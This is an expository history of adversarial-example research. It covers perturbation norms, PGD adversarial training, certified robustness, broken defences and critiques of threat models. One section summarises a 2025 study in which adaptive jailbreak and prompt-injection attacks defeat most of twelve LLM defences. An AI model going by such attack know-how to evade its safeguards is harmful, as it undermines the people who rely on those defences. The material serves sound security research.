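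A change of 0.25 is about 64 storage steps, too large for the argument from precision to apply. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued in a footnote that MNIST pixels in effect record "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate shifts within a range of width 0.5, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The choice of ε therefore already depended on a judgement about human readers.

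The attack needed so little computation that it could be run throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, which cut errors on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also reported a slight drop in errors on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one comparison, and presented it as a benefit in its own right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) still noted that people had reasons other than security for wanting robust models.

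### The return of the attacker

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) brought back the vocabulary of security. Its examples included spammers and a person who alters a stop sign so that a driverless car fails to stop. It also set out a threat model for neural networks.

Papernot and colleagues distinguished four goals an attacker might have. The least ambitious attacker only wants to lower the network's confidence, and the next wants any wrong label. A third wants to produce some input that gets a particular label, and the most ambitious wants a given input to get a particular wrong label. Papernot and colleagues also described five levels of capability, from an attacker who knows the network and its training data down to one who has only a collection of inputs and outputs. They compared this last attacker to a codebreaker who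 has some messages along with their encryptions, and an attacker who can submit inputs and see the outputs to a codebreaker who can have messages of their choice encrypted. They classified the 2013 search for blind spots as an attack with the most ambitious goal.

Their list of capabilities covers what the attacker knows and can query, but not how much the attacker can alter an image. That limit came from their definition of success, which required that people still see the original digit.

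Papernot and colleagues measured an alteration by the number of pixels it changed. Their attack calculates how darkening each pair of pixels would affect the network's score for the target digit and its scores for all the others. It then darkens the most useful pair completely and repeats the process. In 270,000 attempts on MNIST, it succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

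Papernot and colleagues also tested whether people could still read the altered digits, using 349 participants on the online service Mechanical Turk. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to roughly 14% of their pixels changed, and only 71% of digits with more changed. Nearly all the successful attacks changed less than that 14%. The experiments, which Papernot and colleagues called preliminary, support using the pixel count as a rough proxy for what people perceive, at least for handwritten digits and this way of altering them.

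### Three measures of size

These researchers had measured the size of a change in three different ways. If δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) lists the change to each value in an image, the three measures are

- ‖δ‖₀, the number of entries that are not zero;
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the straight-line length;
- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one value.

The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms measure the size of a change to an input. ℓ0 counts how many values changed, and it isn't strictly a norm because doubling a change doesn't double the count. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, under one of these measures, is at most a fixed number ε.

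The choice of measure matters a great deal. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten categories. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual limits on perturbations to these images are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
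| Every value by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| 254 values by 8/255 | 254 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| One value by half its range | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ℓ∞ attacker can make the first change, whose ℓ2 length is (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 attacker's limit. But the ℓ2 attacker can make the last change, which is far outside the ℓ∞ limit. So neither attacker is stronger overall, and a classifier that withstands one may fail against the other. Under a single norm, an attacker with a larger limit is stronger, since a classifier that withstands every change up to ε also withstands every change within a smaller limit.

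### Training against the worst case

With a norm and a limit, the white-box attacker's problem takes one line:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where p says which norm applies. This has nearly the same form as the problem Biggio and colleagues had set for malicious files, except that their distance was meant to reflect the attacker's cost. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

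min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The developer looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst change to each image that the set S permits. Mądry and colleagues wrote that S formalises the adversary's "manipulative power" and that, for images, they chose it to capture perceptual similarity. The same set therefore represented both what an attacker can do and which changes leave an image looking the same. They used the ℓ∞ limit and called better measures of similarity an important subject for future research.

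They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). Like the attack by Biggio and colleagues, PGD follows the gradient in small steps and returns to the limit after overshooting. But it starts from a random point within the limit and moves every pixel value by the same amount at each step.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) trained its CIFAR-10 models on images altered by a seven-step attack. Each step changed a pixel value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the total change to each value was limited to 8. After each attack, the training procedure adjusted the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition held exactly, but the training worked in the paper's experiments.

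If the worst-case loss in the formula is small enough, no permitted attack can succeed. But PGD may miss the worst case. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues took a few images from each collection and ran PGD on each one from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were nearly all alike. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They compared this "first-order" attacker to the attacker in cryptography who has limited computing time.

 

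The evidence for PGD is weaker than this comparison suggests. Cramer and Shoup's proof covers every efficient method of winning their game, whereas the evidence for PGD is only that one kind of search repeatedly reached similar values. Other researchers' defences often failed against cleverer searches, although the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained held up well.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported an MNIST network that labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while a network with ordinary training labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. The paper called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The MNIST network's accuracy also dropped sharply soon after the perturbation limit, ε, passed the value used in training, so the choice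 of ε largely determined which attacks the network learned to withstand.

### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10, without justifying either number in the main text of their paper. The MNIST value is close to the earlier 0.25 but slightly larger than the footnote about ink had allowed. They did argue for an upper limit, because an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is therefore impossible against a competent attacker.

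MNIST is also easier to defend than its large ε suggests. If every pixel in an image is 0 or 1, a perturbation with ε = 0.3 leaves blank pixels at or below 0.3 and inked pixels at or above 0.7, so rounding each pixel recovers the original exactly. Real MNIST images contain some intermediate greys, so rounding doesn't restore them perfectly, but colour photographs have no comparable repair.

For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues had used ε = 0.1, but on rescaled images, so that value can't be compared directly with 8/255. A change of 8/255 is eight times the smallest step the image file can store, or about 3% of the brightness range, and is presumably too small to make anyone mistake one class for another. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) described the usual limits as chosen so that the true label should stay the same, but they took the values themselves from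 "the literature".

Later researchers had a practical reason to keep the same values of ε. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their networks. Croce and colleagues report that it became common to test new ℓ∞ attacks on these networks and on those of one other team. Researchers had to test a new attack at the limit the networks were trained for, or its success would prove little, and they had to test a new defence at the same limit to show that it was better. Anyone who chose a different ε, even for a good reason, could not compare their results directly with earlier ones.

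RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, fixed the perturbation limits at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. An old copy of its table, reproduced in *Initial Query*, includes a note that one entry's developers had used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, a difference of about a tenth of a brightness step.

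### Guarantees within the limit

Attacks need some limit on how much a picture can change, because a large enough change can alter its correct label. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that researchers used the norm of the change as a proxy for visual similarity, which ruled out such cases and let them compare methods numerically. *Position* calls robustness within the limit necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that fails within the limit has a clear defect, but one that passes may still fail on other alterations.

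The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks. Running attacks gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Certificates, which prove that no permitted change can alter the label of a particular image, give a lower bound.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get certificates for large networks. The method adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, asks an ordinary classifier f to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

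g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

If the winning label has probability p, which must be more than one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Altering the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the winning label keeps its majority. With σ = 0.25, a label that wins on 84% of the copies is safe up to a distance of about 0.25, and one that wins on 97.7% is safe up to 0.5. In practice a program estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

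An attacker can use the same calculation. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an adversarial example by the radius around it within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong label.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. Like a proof in cryptography, this guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't rest on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. The permitted changes, however, are tiny for such large images. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by a third of a brightness step, which is less than an 8-bit file can record. An attacker can instead make larger changes to fewer values, within the same limit. The proof also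 depends on using ℓ2 distance, which, like Gaussian noise, is the same in every direction. This symmetry makes the simple formula possible.

### A leaderboard and a growing field

RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and one is a black-box attack. None needs tuning by hand. Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because these features often obstruct the attack without making the classifier much more robust. The rule against randomness also excludes smoothed classifiers, even though they come with proofs of robustness.

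In 2021 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 66.56%. By July 2026, when Bunzel analysed the leaderboard's 98 entries for this limit in *VanillaBench* (2026), the best was 75.28%, and the newest entries dated from 2024. The leading model therefore still failed on about a quarter of the test images when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. It labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. Models on the ℓ2 leaderboard average 76% robust accuracy, against 53% for ℓ∞, which suggests that the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is easier to withstand. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

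The number of papers grew much faster than the scores. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 entries according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, and 13,697 when he stopped updating the list in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda trained a classifier on the list to continue it, and had added another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The newer papers include many on jailbreaks and poisoned training data, so the total is larger than the number of papers on small changes to images. Most of the growth came after Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that defence papers mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern.

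## The attacker who knows the defence, 2017 to 2025

Many of the papers on Carlini's list proposed defences, and most of those defences soon failed. Their developers had typically tested them with attacks written for undefended networks, although Kerckhoffs's principle implies that they should have assumed the attacker knows the defence. The mistake is easy to make because measured robust accuracy counts every failed attack in the defence's favour, even when a better attack would have succeeded.

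### Ten detectors

By 2017, so many attempts to label altered images correctly had failed that researchers were trying to detect and reject the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three attackers. The first attacker doesn't know a detector exists, and the second knows everything about it. The third knows how the developers trained it but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data.

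Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. One had caught 99% of the images altered by simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images altered by a stronger attack, and rejected 28% of unaltered images.

The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten detectors. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. One detector relied on a statistical difference between real and altered MNIST digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the blank border around each digit. Border pixels in real MNIST images are almost always exactly 0. Ordinary attacks happened to make them slightly positive, but an attacker who knows this can leave them unchanged.

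Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector that ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged any image on which the answers varied too much. Their first attack designed for this detector failed, with 60% of the altered images still detected. A second attack, with a different loss function, succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as those that fooled an unprotected network, but people still couldn't see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a working defence. Testing a defence therefore requires an attacker who both knows how it works and tries hard to beat it.

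### Gradients that lead nowhere

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified a common reason why ineffective defences seemed to withstand attacks. They examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven had obfuscated gradients, meaning their design left the attacker with gradients that were missing, wrong or too random to follow. Athalye and colleagues got past six completely and one partially, keeping to the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

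Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" whenever the image's score is above 0.5. One image scores 0.62, and an attacker lowers the score by following its slope. If the developer rounds the score to the nearest tenth, the slope becomes zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't tell which changes would lower the score. But the image is still about as close to a wrong label as it was before, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can follow the slope of the unrounded score instead.

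One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which means training on images altered by an attack, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the defence weaker. Its developers had trained their network against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to withstand a strong one.

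The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute the claims made for either, which were also much more modest than those made for the other defences.

Athalye and colleagues added that an adaptive attack must be designed after the defence is final, and that only the threat model may restrict it. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues also rejected limits on the attacker's computing time, since a classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its randomised defence as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues attacked that defence in a way that accounted for the randomness, its accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

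### Hardness inversion

A reader can sometimes spot a faulty test from the published numbers alone. Gilmer and colleagues used the term hardness inversion for results in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. The defence can't actually do better, because the more powerful attacker can do anything the weaker one can. A white-box attacker, for example, can ignore the model's internals and submit the same images as a black-box attacker, so if the white-box attack does worse, its search has gone wrong.

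The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on images altered to fool a different network. A reader could therefore conclude, without running any experiments, that the true accuracy under attack was at most 67% and that the white-box attack had failed on many images that could be made to fool the network.

The same reasoning gives other checks. Raising ε should never make an attack less successful, and at ε = 0.5, where every image can become the same grey, no classifier can do better than guessing. The paper proposing a defence based on error-correcting codes nevertheless reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%, and presented its graph of accuracy against ε as evidence that the defence was genuine. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues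 reduced the defence's accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

These checks can reveal that a test is flawed, but passing them doesn't guarantee that it is sound. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed a more direct check, planting adversarial examples within the limit and seeing whether the attack finds them. If the attack does hardly better than random search, its failure against the real defence is very weak evidence that the defence works. An attack needs to pass this check, but one that passes may still be too weak.

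### A claim that an experiment can refute

In 2019 Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and others turned this experience into a guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It treats the threat model as the part of a defence that specifies the conditions under which the defence should hold and exactly what it guarantees.

When a defence is meant for security, the threat model describes the actual attackers. But the guide gives two other reasons to study robustness, to test how a system behaves in the worst case and to measure how far machine learning is from human ability. Suppose a system fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it, so the search is useful even if nobody will ever attack the system.

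According to the guide, researchers with these other motives need a threat model too, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. If the claim that a classifier is "robust" covers any change at all, a critic can refute it at once with a large enough change. The developer can dismiss every successful attack as irrelevant if the claim means nothing definite. Athalye and colleagues had given 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full white-box access as an example of a complete claim. Such a claim is specific enough that anyone can try to refute it and everyone will agree on whether the attempt succeeded.

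This gave the term "threat model" a scientific use as well as a protective one. The attacker in such a claim doesn't have to resemble a real attacker, because the role is there to define which inputs the claim covers. The drawback is that a threat model can define those inputs clearly without describing any danger that anyone faces. The guide does ask researchers who claim a security purpose to model a realistic adversary.

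The guide divides the attacker into goals, capabilities and knowledge.

- **Goals.** Not every wrong label has to count as a success. With malicious software, usually only one mistake matters, which is labelling a harmful program harmless.
- **Capabilities.** These need some limit, because an unrestricted attacker could simply alter the network's parameters. The usual one is a maximum distance from the original input.
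- **Knowledge.** The attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't extract it by sending queries. Fresh random numbers for every input qualify. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

To break a defence, critics must also keep to its threat model. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds this limit may be worth publishing, but it doesn't break the defence.

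The guide also says there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even against it. The guide says they regret not making this explicit, and it discourages researchers from citing that paper to justify such tests.

### Thirteen more defences

The share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

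The plainest case is a defence called Ensemble Diversity, which combined several networks that its developers had trained to differ from one another. They reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, after attacks of ten steps, each a tenth of ε. An attack that starts from a random point within the limit might not even reach the opposite edge in ten such steps. Tramèr and colleagues left the defence alone and improved the test one stage at a time:

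| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ten steps, as in the original paper | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Another defence blended each input with other images before classifying it. Its accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% the same network achieved without the blending.

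Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. RobustBench still uses the same four attacks on every entry. Its scores are easier to trust partly because its rules excluded the defences that most needed a human analyst.

### Whether this attacker is too strong

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, blame the standard set by Athalye and colleagues for some of the lack of progress on defences. They argue that it gives attackers unlimited access to an isolated model and requires the defence to be almost perfect. Real models are part of larger systems whose operators can notice an attacker sending thousands of strange queries. Their example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. An attacker who knew 30% of one week's access requests would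 know about 24,700 of them, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140.

A limit on an attacker's queries is easier to justify in a threat model than a limit on computing time. A defender can limit or monitor queries, just as a bank can allow only three PIN guesses because the guesses go through its own machine. The defender can then state that limit in the threat model for others to test. Nobody can enforce a limit on what attackers compute on their own hardware with a copy of the model.

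### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models repeated the old mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Developers had usually tested such defences on a fixed set of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that they hadn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, judged this strictly worse than the field's practice a decade earlier.

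"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) tested twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates (the share of attempts that work) near zero. Against most of the twelve, the rate rose above 90%. For two defences that rely on how the prompt is arranged, it rose from as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks to over 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate program that screens inputs, did better than the other detectors, but 71% of attacks still succeeded.

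The MELON defence relies on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed. They accept defences that depend on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not ones that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. They also say detectors are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

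People were the most reliable attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every case tested. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in 100% and an automated search in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed in each scenario, but it shows that the automated search missed weaknesses that people could find.

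A simple program following gradients found adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than any person could. Against language models, people have done better than programs, because text is harder to search and changing a word can have large and unpredictable effects. Automated graders can also misjudge whether an attack has worked, so Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand. They recommend that companies keep using human testers and tell those testers about every defence in the system.

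## Objections to the norm-bounded attacker, and the replies, from 2018

When Carlini, Wagner and others broke a defence, they stayed within the limit its developers had set on changes to an image. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues objected to the limit itself. They surveyed recent papers on defences and found much the same rules in well over fifty. Under these rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε in some ℓp norm, and wins if the classifier then gets it wrong. Many of these papers cited security as the motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real security problem that fit these rules.

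"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) used "adversarial example" in its broad sense, which doesn't require the input to resemble any other. What an attacker can submit then depends on the situation, and the paper distinguished five cases, called action spaces.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
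| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or does a certain job | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
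| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The pirate who streams the boxing match can crop the picture, put a wide border round it or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they are on the pirate's side. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass an ex-partner needs the victim to be recognisable but doesn't care whether the pictures look edited. In the last three rows there may be no original to compare with, since a spammer can make an image from scratch.

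Gilmer and colleagues found no case, among those they examined, in which the attacker's changes had to be undetectable. They accepted that many attackers would like their changes to be hard to notice, because the attack might then work for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different input.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Researchers most often justified the standard rules with the example of an attacker who makes small alterations to a stop sign so that driverless cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of driverless cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

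"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" questioned whether real attackers would behave as the literature assumed. A driver could fool a traffic camera by slightly altering a number plate, but a misread plate can lead a human to check the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the human as well. An intruder posing as an authorised person could fool face-recognition software with specially printed glasses, but would do better with a disguise that also fools the guard. Some defences for malware detectors assumed that the attacker changes only a few of the detector's features, but malware authors have no reason to care how many they change.

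Spam researchers in the 2000s limited the attacker's changes because each change had a drawback for the spammer. Changing a pixel has no such drawback for an attacker, so the limit needs another justification, which most of these examples lacked.

### Advertisements that must look the same

A few months later, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) offered a case that does fit the rules. Most ad-blockers use lists of web addresses and page code to identify advertisements, and websites evade them by rewriting the code. Perceptual ad-blockers instead recognise advertisements by their appearance. *Percival* (2019) describes one that runs a neural network inside the browser as it draws the page.

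An advertising network that wants to evade such a blocker has a particular advertisement to deliver, and can't keep designing new ones until one gets through. It also wants the page to look the same to the user. Because the blocker runs on users' computers, the network can download a copy and study it, which makes the network a white-box attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues evaded all seven visual detectors they tried. Percival's network missed every advertisement they altered, with no pixel value changed by more than 2/255. Another detector examined a screenshot of the whole page, much of which an advertising network doesn't control. For that one they computed a single faint pattern, of at most 4/255, that could be laid over any advertisement on the BBC's website, and it worked 95% of the time. They also showed that a malicious Facebook user could post an altered picture that made the detector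 block somebody else's post. (They had trained this last kind of detector themselves, in imitation of an unreleased product.)

This is a good answer to the claim that no realistic case exists, but it is better evidence that small attacks are realistic than that defences against only small attacks are valuable. One of the seven detectors was designed to be insensitive to small changes in pixel values, and the researchers got past it by adding up to three empty rows or columns to a logo. Users wouldn't notice that either, but a limit on pixel changes doesn't cover it. An ad-blocker that withstood every change of 4/255 would still face opponents who could use other methods.

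### Lines and backgrounds

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence designed for norm-bounded attacks against an attacker who only has to preserve the content of an image. They used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, which nobody had broken within that limit. They treated the network as a social network's filter against intimate pictures, so the attacker had to keep the digit readable but could otherwise change the image in any way.

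The first attack changed only the background, meaning the pixels more than two steps away from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. The second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still classified the digit correctly. It needed no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries.

Under the rules that Carlini and others later set out in their guide, neither attack breaks the defence, because the changes are far larger than 0.3. In every norm, a limit large enough to allow these changes would also allow images of other digits, so developers can't deal with the attacks by training against a larger ε.

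### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues describe an even simpler attack, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, since all of them misclassified some unaltered images, and many misclassified more than an undefended network did.

Defending a network against altered images can help an attacker who submits only unaltered ones. Suppose, using figures close to those Mądry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, that an ordinary network correctly labels 95% of unaltered images but none that an attacker has altered within the limit, while a defended network correctly labels 87% of the unaltered images and 46% of the altered ones. Someone who submits ten unaltered images has about a 40% chance of getting at least one mistake from the ordinary network, and about a 75%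 chance with the defended one.

The defended network may still be the better choice if enough of its inputs come from attackers who alter images. Let a be their share of all inputs. The two networks are equally accurate when

0.95(1 − a) = 0.87(1 − a) + 0.46a,

which gives a = 0.08/0.54, or about 15%. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. The answer depends on treating all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as any other, the break-even share falls to about 1.7%.

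Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate section of the paper. His co-authors had reasoned that a classifier that misclassifies more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the amount of error usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. His fast gradient sign method produces only one altered image for each original. These altered images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an undefended network misclassifies most of them. Errors of this kind often carry over to other networks.

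Goodfellow recommended choosing a network according to how often it will be attacked, because he thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. In his example, a network trained with adversarial logit pairing was a better choice than an undefended one if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method was never the best of the three. These results came from an attack of only ten steps, and short attacks often make a defence look stronger than it is, so the true break-even share could be higher.

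Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the attacker's aim. The test set attack suits an attacker who is satisfied with any mistake, such as a troll who wants to get any offensive picture onto a website, but not an advertiser who has to deliver one particular advertisement.

### What people see

The limit on pixel changes was supposed to ensure that an altered image still looked like the original. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) splits this into two claims. A limit is necessary for similarity if every image that looks like the original falls within it, and sufficient if every image within it looks like the original.

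Two images can look alike without a small ℓ2 distance between them. A small photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog after being turned and shifted slightly, but nearly every pixel has changed, and the ℓ2 distance from the original can be over 15. The usual limit for images of that size is 0.5.

To test whether a limit on the size of changes is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues had 399 people label images online. One group saw the originals, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images with changes of about the same size that were meant to fool people as well. The table shows how often people in each group gave the correct label.

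| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, distance of 6 (ℓ2) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, at most 0.1 per value (ℓ∞) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result for digits is the most damaging. Papernot and colleagues had found that people could usually read digits after a program had changed up to 14% of their pixels. But when one of Sharif's team chose the pixels by hand, changing under 5% was enough to turn one digit into another. The number of changed pixels is therefore a very poor guide to whether a digit is still readable.

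The results for photographs are weaker evidence against the convention because the changes were so large. The ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual limit, and the ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it might be impossible to fool people within lower limits.

Goodfellow defended norms on practical grounds. Anyone who tests a classifier on altered images needs the right label for each one, and a norm lets them apply a known image's label to every nearby image without asking a person. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow acknowledged that some norms do this better than others, and explained why most researchers used ℓ∞. In one of his examples, a 3 and a 7 from MNIST differ in only 63 pixels. A limit on the number of changed pixels could easily let an attacker turn one into the other. But at least one of those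 pixels goes from blank to full ink, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 rules the change out.

### Rotations

Sharif's dog example came from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the classifier as correct only if it got every one right.

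| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, unaltered images | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| Ordinary, worst rotation and shift | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes, worst rotation and shift | 1% | 6% | not tested |
| Against rotations and shifts, with voting | 98% | 82% | 56% |

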